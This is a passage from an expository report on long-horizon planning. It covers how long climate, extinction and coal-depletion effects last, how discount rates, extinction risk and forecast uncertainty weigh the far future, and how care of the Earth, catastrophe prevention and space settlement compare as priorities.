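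Barker, Lisiecki and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct roles for precession, obliquity, and eccentricity in Pleistocene 100-kyr glacial cycles*, think the next ice age would naturally begin much sooner. Because old sediments are hard to date precisely, they looked at the shape of each change, measuring how long the world took to come out of an ice age and start into the next. They found that the wobble of Earth's axis does most to trigger the end of an ice age, while a decrease in its tilt brings on the next one. The tilt is decreasing now, and they calculate that without human emissions, ice would be growing fastest about 7,700 years from now, give or take 3,400.

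The disagreement is partly about which latitude matters. Forecasts of a 50,000-year wait are based on summer sunlight at 65 degrees north, which depends strongly on the wobble, and the wobble's effect is weak at present. Barker and colleagues point out that ice sheets must start growing farther north, beyond about 70 degrees, where tilt matters more. Their rule fits the earlier warm periods that also had a nearly circular orbit, but it comes from only about ten ice ages and leaves out the level of carbon dioxide, which Kaufhold and colleagues treat as decisive. Barker and colleagues consider an ice age highly unlikely while carbon dioxide stays above its preindustrial level, so if they are right, human emissions have almost certainly postponed one already.

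Lasting effects can also be welcome. Many people would be glad if carbon emissions prevented the next ice age, which would bury much of Canada and Scandinavia under ice. But burning more fuel today is a poor way to prevent it, because that would warm the climate now, tens of thousands of years before the benefit. Raising carbon dioxide by 20 ppm takes about 43 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly four years of today's fossil emissions. If they still had fuel to burn, people 50,000 years from now could release that much themselves and add more as the sea absorbed it.

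### How long nature takes to replace lost species

An extinct species does not come back, but evolution produces new ones. Biologists measure the damage by the evolutionary return time, which is how long a region needs to regain a given number of species as others arrive and existing ones split, after allowing for natural extinctions.

In *The macroevolutionary impact of recent and imminent mammal extinctions on Madagascar*, Michielsen, Goodman and colleagues (2023) estimated how long the island, which has unusually good records, would take to regain the number of mammal species it had before people arrived. About 249 species of land mammal lived there when people settled some 2,500 years ago, and 30 have since died out, including 17 kinds of lemur. The researchers used evolutionary trees to estimate how often species arrived, split and died out before people came, then ran those rates forward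 from today. Non-flying mammals would need 2.9 million years to regain their earlier number, and bats 1.6 million.

If every species now under threat also died out, only 91 would remain. Non-flying mammals would then need 23 million years to return to today's number. The difference is so large because arrivals from the mainland are rare. All the non-flying species that people found on Madagascar descend from about five arrivals over some 60 million years. New species therefore come almost entirely from existing species splitting, which happens less often when fewer species survive.

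The figure of 23 million years is uncertain. It was 7 million with the 2010 threat list, and most of the increase since then reflects better information. Of the species now on the list, 57 had not been assessed in 2010 or had too little data. Counting only species that moved from safe to threatened during the decade, the increase is about 2 million years. The list also includes species classed only as vulnerable, many of which may survive. It is also uncertain how many of the 30 past losses people caused. The researchers found a proposed human link for 16 and a natural cause for four, with the rest unclear. Even when they attributed as few losses to people as the evidence allowed, non-flying mammals needed 1.7 million years to recover.

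How long the damage from extinctions lasts depends on where species are lost as well as how many. New Zealand's land birds lost 30 species and would take 50 million years to recover, while Caribbean bats lost 13 and would take 8 million.

*Mammal diversity will take millions of years to recover from the current biodiversity crisis*, a 2018 paper by Matt Davis, Søren Faurby and Jens-Christian Svenning, makes a related calculation for mammals as a whole. It measures evolutionary history instead of counting species, adding up the lengths of the branches on the mammal family tree, so losing the last aardvark counts for far more than losing one of many similar mice. More than 300 mammal species have gone extinct since the last ice age began, and with them over 2.5 billion years of separate evolution. The paper estimates that even if extinction falls back to its natural rate within 50 years, mammals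 would need 5 to 7 million years to recover the diversity they had before modern humans spread, and 3 to 5 million to get back to today's level. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts at least 351 mammal species lost in the past 126,000 years, only 80 of them since 1500.

The fossil record also points to slow recovery. In 2000 James Kirchner and Anne Weil studied the rates at which groups of sea animals appeared and vanished over hundreds of millions of years. They found that new groups appeared fastest about 10 million years after a wave of extinctions, and that the delay was about the same for small and large waves. But in 2006 Peter Lu and colleagues found that correcting for gaps in the fossil record removes most of this pattern, so the 10-million-year estimate is less certain than the calculations from living species.

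Return times of 3, 7 and 23 million years are all longer than a million-year planning horizon, so a planner can treat the losses as permanent in each case without settling the differences. The planner needs to know how many species would die out and how much they would have mattered to the people and ecosystems that lose them. The return times don't refer to the same animals coming back, so in 23 million years Madagascar might have as many mammal species as it has now but no lemurs.

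### Is extinction slowing down?

Many biologists say that a sixth mass extinction has begun, comparable to the one that killed the dinosaurs. In 2025 the evolutionary ecologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens argued that the record of the past 500 years doesn't support this. They studied 912 plant and animal species that had died out since about 1500, as Stolte (2025) reports in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*. Losses of plants, insects and their relatives, and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and then declined. Most of the lost species lived on islands, where rats, pigs and goats brought by people caused many of the extinctions.

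Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, repeated the analysis for genera, the groups one level above species. They found 102 extinct genera, less than 0.5% of those that conservation bodies have assessed. Three quarters lived only on islands, and extinctions were highest in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s.

One weakness is that conservation bodies often wait decades before they declare a species extinct, which makes recent decades look better than they were. Wiens and Saban tested for this by dropping the 2010s, and the decline in extinctions remained. When they added genera that are possibly extinct, the decades with the highest extinction rates stayed the same, although some decades between the 1960s and the 2000s also had fairly high rates. A harder problem is that conservation bodies have assessed only 3 per cent of the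 genera of insects, spiders and their relatives. *Circling the drain*, a 2022 review, argues that many small invertebrates have died out without anyone recording it.

Other critics object to the emphasis. Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich, whose 2023 study Wiens and Saban were answering, say in Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?* that shrinking populations matter more than whether the last individual of a species is alive. Ehrlich thinks people are losing the ability to sustain civilisation. Snail specialist Robert Cowie and two colleagues also replied critically. According to an opinion piece in The Spectator Australia that sides with Wiens, Cowie argued in the letter that playing down the extinction helps people who would happily let it happen.

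The concern about shrinking populations is stronger over the next century than over a million years. A bee population that falls by 90 per cent can recover within decades if people stop poisoning it, while extinction is permanent. But small populations are also more likely to die out, so the two concerns are hard to separate in practice.

A fall in the yearly extinction rate does not bring back species that people have already wiped out. It does matter for forecasting future losses, on which the two sides are closer than their argument suggests. Saban and Wiens say that past losses are a poor guide to future ones, because the main threat has moved from invasive species on islands to habitat destruction on continents. Wiens told Science News that climate change could still wipe out 30 or 40 per cent of all species over the next 100 years, which is less than the 75 per cent he requires for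 a mass extinction. *Forty years later*, a 2023 review of the fossil evidence, notes that scientists have no agreed definition of mass extinction, but describes the present rate as undoubtedly among the highest ever.

By either account, most of the avoidable loss has not happened yet. On Madagascar, 30 species have gone extinct and 128 are threatened. Stolte quotes Wiens saying that conservation is one reason extinction rates fell.

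### Coal for a second industrial revolution

Burning a coal seam is irreversible over every time horizon this report uses, because new seams take millions of years to form. Much of the world's coal formed about 300 million years ago.

In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill argues that burning easily reached coal could make it harder to recover from a collapse of civilisation. A nuclear war or an engineered disease might destroy industrial society without killing everyone. The survivors would have to rebuild industry, and nearly every country that has industrialised relied on fossil fuels. The first to do so used coal that miners could reach with simple tools. If people today burn what remains of that coal, the survivors might never get beyond farming, which would turn a long setback into an existential catastrophe. MacAskill is fairly optimistic that survivors would recover, but he counts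 the loss of easy coal among the things that could stop them.

Repeating Britain's industrial revolution would take only a small share of the world's remaining coal. Britain mined roughly 2 to 3 billion tonnes between 1700 and 1850, a period that covers most of its industrial revolution. That is about a quarter of one per cent of today's known reserves, which total about a trillion tonnes. The world now burns nearly 9 billion tonnes a year. The remaining coal would be hard to reach, because miners have already taken most of the shallow coal near old industrial towns, and much of the rest lies under tens of metres of rock that nobody would remove without powered machines.

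Survivors would also have advantages that the British of 1700 lacked, including steel in ruined cities, some surviving books, and the knowledge that electricity and engines are possible. Brazil still smelts some of its iron with charcoal, and a river can drive a generator. In his 2015 essay *Out of the Ashes*, the science writer Lewis Dartnell concluded that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at the least, though perhaps not impossible.

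The value of leaving shallow coal in the ground depends on guesses. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a collapse with survivors, and that losing all shallow coal lowers their chance of recovering from 90 to 85 per cent. Keeping the coal then adds 0.05 × 0.05, or a quarter of a percentage point, to the chance that industrial civilisation continues, which would be an enormous benefit. But if survivors could rely on charcoal and scrap, losing the coal might lower their chance of recovering only from 90 to 89.9 per cent, and the benefit of keeping it would be 50 times smaller. Nobody has evidence that rules out either figure.

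Leaving a few shallow coal fields on each continent would give survivors nearly all of the benefit, and leaving another 500 billion tonnes in deep seams would add very little. The argument therefore supports setting aside particular deposits more than ending coal use, for which climate change is the better reason.

Any such reserve also has to stay unmined until a collapse. If a government protects a field for 80 years and its successors then sell the mining rights, survivors in the year 2500 are no better off. Cheap clean energy protects a field better than a legal ban because it removes the reason to mine it. It also lowers emissions.

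Other kinds of depletion are often less permanent than they seem. Using copper or iron scatters the metal but does not destroy it, so later people can, with effort, recover it from scrap and rubbish tips. But burning fossil fuel uses up its stored energy permanently.

### Harms that fade and harms that people can repair

Some environmental damage is temporary. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, and scientists expect the hole over Antarctica to close by about 2066. Soot washes out of the air in weeks. A felled forest can regrow within a century or two if its species survive nearby.

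But a temporary harm can cause a permanent one. Most of the warming from fossil fuels will pass within a few tens of thousands of years, but a frog species that dies out at the peak stays extinct. A planner therefore has to ask the three questions about the consequences of a harm as well as the harm itself. Emissions matter on very long horizons mainly because they can cause such permanent losses, even though only about 4 per cent of the carbon dioxide is left after 100,000 years.

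The opposite mistake is to ignore repair. Anyone who says that today's emissions will shape the climate for half a million years is assuming that nobody in all that time will remove the carbon. Removing 500 billion tonnes of carbon from the air would mean capturing about 1,830 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At $200 a tonne, which is less than today's plants charge, this would cost $367 trillion, about three times the world's annual economic output. No government would pay that in this century, but spread over 500 years it comes to about $730 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's present output.

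A planner can account for the possible removal of carbon dioxide by assigning it a probability. If there is an even chance that people will remove the excess from the air within 1,000 years, the expected harm from carbon dioxide after that date is half as large. The harm before then stays the same, as do consequences that removal can't reverse, such as extinctions and perhaps the loss of Greenland's ice. Biologists already store seeds and frozen cells, so it may become possible to restore some extinct species, but only those that were collected.

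| Effect | How long it lasts if nobody intervenes | Could later people undo it? | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinning of the ozone layer | Decades | They are doing so | No |
| Extra carbon dioxide in the air | Three quarters gone in 200 to 1,800 years, about 4 per cent left after 100,000 | Yes, at a high cost | Yes, if others would burn the same fuel later |
| Higher seas | 10,000 years or more, until ice sheets regrow | Partly, because lost ice may not return | No, except for small natural changes |
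| Delay to the next ice age | From nothing to more than 500,000 years | Yes, by removing carbon dioxide | No; it would start about 10,000 or 50,000 years from now |
| Madagascar's non-flying mammals lost so far | 2.9 million years to regain the number | No | For a few species, probably |
| The same, if threatened species also go | 23 million years to regain today's number | Only by saving them first | Not soon; a mammal species lasts about a million years on average |
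| Lost evolutionary history of all mammals | 5 to 7 million years | No | Only a small part |
| Burned coal | Millions of years or more | No, but substitutes exist | Yes, if later people would mine it |

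## Deciding how much the far future counts

Once a planner knows that an effect will last, the next question is how much weight to give its later years. Economists usually count a harm for less the later it comes, by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. The percentage compounds, so over a long period the choice of rate can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose a loss costs people 1 unit of welfare every year for a million years. With a rate of zero, the total is 1,000,000 units. At 0.1 per cent a year it is about 1,000, and at 3 per cent about 33. (For a harm that lasts long enough, the total is roughly 1 divided by the rate.)

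At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a harm of one unit a year comes to about 33 units whether it lasts 300 years or a million. A government deciding whether to dam a valley would therefore treat a reservoir that lasts 300 years and a snail species that would otherwise survive for a million as if they lasted equally long.

People give three reasons for giving the far future less weight: it comes later, there may be nobody alive then, and nobody can foresee how present choices will affect it. These are separate claims, each with a different kind of evidence.

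### Whether being later is a reason in itself

The usual starting point is a rule named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who wrote on the subject in 1928:

discount rate = pure time preference + (growth rate × how fast extra income loses value)

Pure time preference discounts later welfare solely because it is later. The rest of the discounting rule concerns wealth. If people in 2100 are richer than people today, an extra $100 will do less for them. Economists often use a number between 1 and 2 for how fast extra income loses value. At 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and at 2 it is worth a quarter as much.

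Climate economists have used this rule to reach very different answers. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a pure time preference of 0.1 per cent, growth of 1.3 per cent and a value of 1 for the last term, which gives 1.4 per cent a year. William Nordhaus preferred a pure time preference of about 1.5 per cent, growth of about 2 per cent and a value of about 2 for the last term, which gives 5.5 per cent. At Stern's rate, $1 trillion of climate damage in 100 years counts for about $250 billion today, compared with less than $5 billion at Nordhaus's rate.

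The growth part of the discount rate applies to money and the things money can replace. It does not make a rich person's death or chronic pain any less bad. Growth also has to slow to almost nothing long before a million years have passed. If incomes grew by 2 per cent a year, they would multiply by 10<sup>80</sup>, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in about 9,300 years. If later people become poorer, the growth part turns negative and their losses count for more. Over a million years, then, how much the future counts depends almost entirely on pure time preference.

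Most philosophers who have written on pure time preference think the rate should be zero. Ramsey called any other rate "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that when people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness. Simon Caney, quoted in Lloyd's *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (2021), compares discounting by date of birth to discriminating by race or gender, since none of these is a reason to care less about someone. It is also hard to accept that, at a rate of only 1 per cent a year, one death today outweighs 20,000 deaths in a thousand years' time.

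Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen also argued in 1992 that a planner who cares whether later people will be richer, or less likely to exist, should estimate these things directly. Both are only roughly related to how far in the future people live, so a yearly percentage discount will be wrong whenever that relationship doesn't hold.

Economists have raised a technical objection to treating all generations equally. If there will be infinitely many generations, a future in which each gets 1 unit of welfare and a future in which each gets 2 both add up to infinity, so a planner cannot rank them by their totals. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans showed that a few mild-looking conditions on how to rank infinite futures commit the planner to some impatience, meaning a preference for welfare that comes sooner. In 1965 Peter Diamond proved that no ranking can treat all generations equally, always prefer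 a future that is better for some generation and worse for none, and avoid sudden jumps when two futures differ only slightly.

These results are important for the theory of infinite futures, but they put no pressure on a million-year horizon. Forty thousand generations make a finite sum, and a planner can rank finite sums with a rate of zero. Even with an infinite future, the planner could give up the condition about jumps instead of equal treatment. (Economists also object that a zero rate would require people today to save enormous amounts, but that is an argument about how much sacrifice anyone can demand.)

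A better objection appeals to special ties. Lloyd imagines a woman who will spend her whole life in a military bunker and can switch off only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in one town in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in another town in 70 years. Many people think she should stop the first. Lloyd concludes that nearness in time strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives, much as family ties do. A critic might blame weak imagination, as Ramsey did, but Lloyd answers that all 11,000 people are strangers to the woman and that we can imagine the two towns as almost identical.

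Lloyd's view would not make the far future negligible, because Lloyd argues that discounting is plausible only if the weight given to the future levels off at some value above zero. If it levelled off at a tenth, the loss of 1 unit a year for a million years would still count for at least 100,000 units. A constant yearly rate, by contrast, would have to be at least 0.26 per cent to explain the choice in the bunker, and at that rate a life 10,000 years from now would count for almost nothing.

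Other philosophers discount the far future because distance in time tends to go with something else that matters morally. Andreas Mogensen argues that humanity as a whole has stronger duties to its closer kin than to its remote descendants. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, think the discount rate this supports is too low to threaten longtermism. Duncan Purves relies on the non-identity problem. The later a victim of some policy lives, the more likely she is to owe her existence to that policy, which weakens her complaint if her life is worth living. This reason for discounting also stops growing after some centuries, because by then practically everyone alive will owe their existence to the policy.

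All these arguments concern what people owe one another, so they don't settle which outcome is worse. They also apply better to helping people than to harming them. Parents may feed their own child before a stranger's, but that doesn't entitle them to poison the stranger's well. Special ties are therefore a fair reason to spend more on clinics today than on people in the year 500,000, but a poor reason to leave those people a ruined planet. For judging how bad an outcome is, zero remains the best-supported discount rate.

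### Weitzman's argument for a falling rate

In 1998 the American economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the right discount rate is itself a reason to use a lower rate for later effects. Suppose the right rate is either 1 or 5 per cent, with an even chance of each. The planner should average the weights that the two rates give to a future unit, which produces a different result from using the average rate of 3 per cent.

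| Years ahead | Weight at 1 per cent | Weight at 5 per cent | Average weight | Yearly rate that gives the average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.614 | 0.760 | 2.8 per cent |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.008 | 0.189 | 1.7 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | almost 0 | 0.00002 | 1.1 per cent |

If a planner is unsure which discount rate is right and averages the discount factors, a possible rate of 5 per cent contributes almost nothing to the average after a thousand years. The effective rate therefore falls towards the lowest one the planner thinks possible. This result depends on the uncertain rate persisting over time. If the rate varied randomly from year to year, high and low years would average out and the decline would largely disappear.

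Weitzman was thinking of uncertain returns on investment, but the same arithmetic applies to someone unsure about pure time preference. Suppose this person thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the right rate is zero and a 90 per cent chance that it is 3 per cent. The million-year loss then counts for 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 33, or about 100,000 units. Discounting at the average rate of 2.7 per cent would give only 37. Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that philosophers disagree about whether people should average over moral views as they do over facts. Anyone who does not average has to choose a single rate and defend it.

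### The chance that anyone will be there

A harm to people in the year 500,000 matters only if people exist then. Almost everyone accepts the chance of extinction as a reason to discount the far future, though they disagree about how large that chance is. Pure time preference is a more contested reason.

In the simplest model, humanity faces the same risk *r* of ending in every century. If *v* is the value of one century, the chance of getting through the first century is 1 − *r*, through two (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Adding these chances for all the centuries to come and multiplying by *v* gives the expected value of the future:

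v(1 − r) / r

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. With *r* at 1/6, the formula gives 5*v*, so the future is worth only as much as five centuries. For the expected future to last a million years, the risk would have to be near 1 in 10,000 per century.

| Risk per century | Expected length of the future | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
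|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 500 years | 16 per cent | practically none |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 years | 90 per cent | practically none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99,900 years | 99 per cent | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 999,900 years | 99.9 per cent | 37 per cent |

Natural risks seem low enough to put humanity close to the bottom row. The lowest probable upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors derived from the survival of the genus *Homo* is a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. Whether humanity can expect to last anything like a million years therefore depends mostly on the dangers people create.

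Ord's 1 in 6 estimate covers only this century, and applying it to every later century assumes that the risk never falls. If the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 per century afterwards, the expected future is about 833,000 years long. If the risk stays at 1 in 6 for ten centuries before falling, the expected future is still about 160,000 years. It drops to 500 years only if the risk stays at 1 in 6 permanently.

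The idea that extinction risk is unusually high now and will fall later is called the "time of perils", after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. Schmidt and Barrett think that anyone who wants to plan for millions or billions of years by preventing extinction arguably has to accept it. The main argument for it is that people may build better defences and spread beyond Earth. Tarsney doubts that this is enough. Settling other planets protects well against asteroids and supervolcanoes but gives limited protection against war or engineered diseases. Later technology may also bring new dangers, since hardly anyone a century ago could have imagined the ones that most worry people now.

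According to Schmidt and Barrett, Cowen thinks the yearly risk of extinction is high enough that people should mainly consider the next few thousand years.

Nobody knows the long-run risk, and the uncertainty has the same effect as in Weitzman's argument. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk stays at 1 in 6 per century forever and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected future is about 100,000 years long. It falls to about 10,000 years only if a planner is 99 per cent sure that the risk will stay at 1 in 6, and such confidence would be hard to justify. Tarsney adds that each period humanity survives is some evidence that the risk was low all along.

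For any project, the planner should use the background risk, which is the chance per century that civilisation ends from causes other than the one the project addresses. Background risk also affects the value of reducing any one risk, which matters when comparing priorities.

The chance that humanity survives also doesn't affect how much every future harm counts equally. If lemurs matter only because people enjoy or depend on them, their loss stops mattering when people are gone. If they matter for their own sake, their loss still matters after that, and the relevant risk is that the lemurs would have died out anyway.

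### How well anyone can foresee the effects

People's forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they look. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) summarises a check of old technology forecasts by Fye and colleagues (2013). Of the forecasts for up to ten years ahead, 38 or 39 per cent came true on time, counting those that were off by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's length. Only 14 per cent of the forecasts for 11 years or more did.

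Forecast accuracy declines faster on some subjects than on others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, all on matters that seldom change. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster on the subjects where specialists had no advantage to begin with. In economics, *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* found that simple statistical models gave reasonably well-calibrated ranges 10 and 25 years ahead, though such ranges can be very wide.

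There is little other evidence on how well people make long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that we can learn little from them, partly because forecasters often worded them too vaguely to score. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that reach more than a century ahead.

David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt wrote a chapter on the prospects of forecasting the far future for the volume that Greaves and colleagues edited. Bernard has also tried to measure how fast forecasts lose their value, in Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*. The data came from eight randomised trials of programmes such as cash grants and deworming in poor countries, which followed people for 5 to 20 years. Bernard predicted the later results from the earlier ones, and the error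 grew roughly linearly with how far ahead the predictions reached.

Bernard then combined each forecast with a starting belief that a programme does nothing, giving less weight to a forecast the noisier it was. Extending the line far beyond 20 years, a forecast keeps a tenth of its weight after 561 years and a hundredth after 6,168. (Bernard also gives these as 1,600 and 18,000 years.) Both pairs fit a simple formula:

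weight after *t* years = 1 / (1 + *kt*)

Here *k* is about 0.016 for the shorter times and 0.006 for the longer ones. This weight falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. With these weights, a loss of 1 unit a year for a million years adds up to between 600 and 1,500 units, about half of which comes from after the year 10,000. A constant rate of 0.1 per cent gives a similar total, but almost none of it comes from after that year.

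Going from 20 years of data to 18,000 is a very large extrapolation, and Bernard says the result changes widely with the assumptions. The trials also concerned household welfare, which is far harder to predict over centuries than whether an extinct bird will stay extinct. Still, the exercise supports giving uncertain forecasts less weight instead of none, and so does short-run evidence. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed 53,298 forecasts of the results of social science studies. The forecasters tended to overestimate the effects, but their average forecast was still a good guide to the actual ones.

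### Tarsney's epistemic challenge

The difficulty of forecasting is an argument against longtermism if our ability to foresee effects shrinks faster than the stakes grow. Tarsney calls this the epistemic challenge and tests it on a charity with $1 million to spend. The charity could fund public health in poor countries, which would save about 333 lives, equivalent to 10,000 years of healthy life. Alternatively, it could fund work on preventing human extinction, which would very slightly raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years.

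Tarsney deliberately uses a low estimate of how much a million dollars would raise the chance of survival. He supposes that all of humanity's labour for a thousand years, about 10<sup>16</sup> hours, would raise it by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of those hours, so its proportional share of the increase is 2 × 10<sup>-14</sup>.

If the charity prevents human extinction, the difference it makes lasts until something erases it. A later catastrophe could destroy humanity anyway, or another intelligent species could have evolved and taken humanity's place if humanity had died out. If such events happen at a constant rate, the expected difference shrinks by the same percentage every year, as it would with a discount rate. A planner can therefore ask how low the rate has to be for the extinction work to be the better choice.

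If people stay on Earth, with 6 billion years of healthy life lived each year, the answer is:

2 × 10<sup>-14</sup> × 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> / 10,000 = 1.2 × 10<sup>-8</sup>

This allows no more than about 1.2 such events in 100 million years, which is very demanding. A civilisation that could expect to last a million years would have a rate of about one in a million a year, and the extinction work would do about 1 per cent as much good as the health programme. If humanity settles other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of people keeps growing, so the rate can be as high as 1.35 in 10,000 a year.

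These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion improvement in humanity's chances and the future held 100 times as much welfare per year, the threshold on Earth would rise to 6 in 1,000 a year, which Tarsney thinks a civilisation could easily meet. Some published estimates suggest that $1 million buys an even larger improvement.

Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the challenge if people are willing to act on very small probabilities of enormous benefits. The case is much weaker if they are less willing to take such gambles, particularly if humanity never leaves Earth. Tarsney also suspects that we should think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions. If events that erase the effects of today's actions occur once every 100,000 years on average, nearly all the benefit arrives within one or two million years,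 even with space settlement.

### Effects that cancel out, and effects that don't

Tarsney's model assumes that people can put a probability on everything that matters, which some philosophers doubt. James Lenman argued in 2000 that even small acts change who is later born and so have huge, unforeseeable consequences. Holding a door open today might lead to the birth of a tyrant in 2400. If such consequences outweigh everything we can foresee, we seem to be clueless about which acts are best.

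A common reply is that these possibilities cancel out. Holding the door is no more likely to produce a tyrant than to prevent one, so the expected difference is zero and the remote effects can be ignored. Hilary Greaves accepted this reply in 2016 for cases like the door, where nobody has any reason to expect one remote result over its opposite. But in cases of what she calls complex cluelessness, people have real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Malaria nets save children, and they also affect family size, incomes and land use for generations. Each of these effects could help or harm people in the year 3000, and we can't honestly call the chances exactly equal.

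Mogensen argues that people in this position should not assign one exact probability to each result, and that their evidence may then not let them rank even quite different donations. Tarsney's calculation does not address this problem because it assumes exact probabilities.

Complex cluelessness affects short-term projects as well as long-term ones, because building a clinic also has effects in the distant future. Ignoring everything after the first century is therefore not a neutral way to avoid the problem. It is more useful to look for effects that a planner can foresee without forecasting how societies will change.

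An effect is easier to foresee over a long period if it depends on a physical or biological process that scientists understand, and if both possible outcomes tend to last, so that the difference between them does too. It also helps to have good reason to think that one outcome is better than the other, whatever later people are like. Burying a piece of corrosion-proof metal meets the first two conditions, as Tarsney remarks of a similar case, but it would benefit nobody.

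The extinction of a species does well on all three. We don't need a social forecast to know that an extinct lemur will not return by the year 500,000. We don't know how much people will care about lemurs then, but they can choose whether to keep them only if lemurs survive. Extinction is not always bad, since few people would mourn the malaria parasite.

Human extinction also has lasting effects, and so, to a lesser degree, does survival. It is less certain that preventing extinction is good than many writers suggest. On the total view, preserving a long future is good if the lives in it will be good, but a person-affecting view gives this far less weight. Still, both views count the deaths of people alive at the time of a catastrophe, so preventing extinction rarely turns out to be bad on either view.

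Carbon dioxide is a mixed case because scientists can estimate how much will remain in the air after 100,000 years, but not whether people then will welcome it. A planner can give full weight to the heat, rising seas and extinctions of the next few thousand years and leave the delay of the next ice age out of the calculation.

Laws and institutions are harder to foresee because later people can change them, but they can last. Schmidt and Barrett note that the United States Constitution still constrains decisions more than two centuries after its adoption, and that former colonies still struggle with institutions the colonisers set up. They think a reform can plausibly improve life over a few thousand years, but that a claim about millions of years needs more contested assumptions.

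### The mistake of using one rate for everything

A single discount rate that combines lateness, survival and predictability will give wrong answers, because the three apply to different things. The growth term in Ramsey's rule applies to money. The discount for survival applies to every harm that depends on people being there, and it falls as the risk of extinction falls. Predictability varies by effect, and for some effects the uncertainty hardly grows over time.

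Suppose a government compares a legal reform with the protection of a species, each worth 1 unit a year to the people alive. It sets pure time preference at zero and background risk at 1 in 1,000 per century. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that later politicians will undo the reform, so the reform is worth about 100 units in total. The species will survive the full million years if protected and disappear for good if not. With only a 50 per cent chance that later people will value the species, protecting it is worth about 50,000 units. If the government instead used a single discount rate of 3 per cent, the reform and the protection would each be worth about 33 units.

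Small rates cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. Stern's 0.1 per cent, which was meant to represent the annual chance of extinction, looks close to zero but amounts to a risk of nearly 10 per cent over a century. An analyst who uses it in a million-year calculation is assuming that humanity will last only about another 1,000 years on average, and 99.9 per cent of the total will come from the first 7,000 years. If the analyst also multiplies by a separate estimate of the chance of survival, the calculation counts the risk of extinction twice.

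## Comparing care of the Earth, preventing catastrophe and settling space

Once planners have decided how much later years count, they can compare projects. People who think in millions of years mostly argue for looking after the planet, preventing disasters that humanity could not recover from, or settling other worlds. In *Needed Now*, the astronomer Sandra Faber complains that the environmental movement has no shared vision for humanity and Earth on this timescale. Seth Baum offers something close to one in an argument that puts the three projects in order.

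### Why space can wait

Baum starts by noting that Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion years, while stars will go on shining for about 10<sup>14</sup> years, 100,000 times as long. Almost all the time in which people could live therefore comes after Earth is uninhabitable. Anyone who values later lives as much as present ones should want humanity to leave eventually.

Baum concludes that preventing catastrophe on Earth is more urgent than developing spaceflight. A billion years is far longer than anyone is likely to need to learn how to settle space, and only a catastrophe that permanently ended humanity's ability to leave Earth could take away that chance.

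Humanity would lose little by delaying space settlement. If the first settlers leave 10,000 years later than they could have, humanity loses 10,000 of its 10<sup>14</sup> years. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction reduces humanity's expected future by 10<sup>8</sup> years, 10,000 times as much. The loss from delay is greater if the population would have been growing in the meantime, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error.

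In this argument, care of the planet matters mainly as a way to avoid permanent collapse. Cleaning up one river may make no difference in the year 500,000, though Baum warns that local changes can have wide effects. The order of priorities also depends on uncertain facts. Baum and colleagues note that settling space quickly could be the right priority if people can do so before a catastrophe strikes, and that improving life in the near term could be right if nothing done today changes the long run.

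Tonn gives care of the planet a firmer place, with three principles:

1. Ensure that life on Earth survives into the distant future.
2. Ensure that *Homo sapiens* does.
3. Protect the potential of Earth's life to outlast the planet.

Life as a whole comes first because species depend on one another for food and oxygen, and Tonn fears that if enough ecosystems failed, the failures would spread. Not every ecosystem has to be kept as it is, because conditions will change whatever people do and life has to be free to evolve with them. People come second because no other species can foresee an asteroid impact or carry life to another star.

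Tonn considers whether life would be better off without people. That would be true only if the chance of another intelligent species evolving, multiplied by its chance of then taking life beyond Earth, exceeded the chance that people will do so. If people have a 10 per cent chance of success and a successor species has a 20 per cent chance of evolving, the successor would need more than a 50 per cent chance of success. Tonn sees no reason to expect it to do so much better than people would.

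Baum's argument needs the third principle, because waiting is safe only if people keep the ability to leave Earth. They could lose it without any catastrophe, if a small and contented population used up all the concentrated energy or forgot its science.

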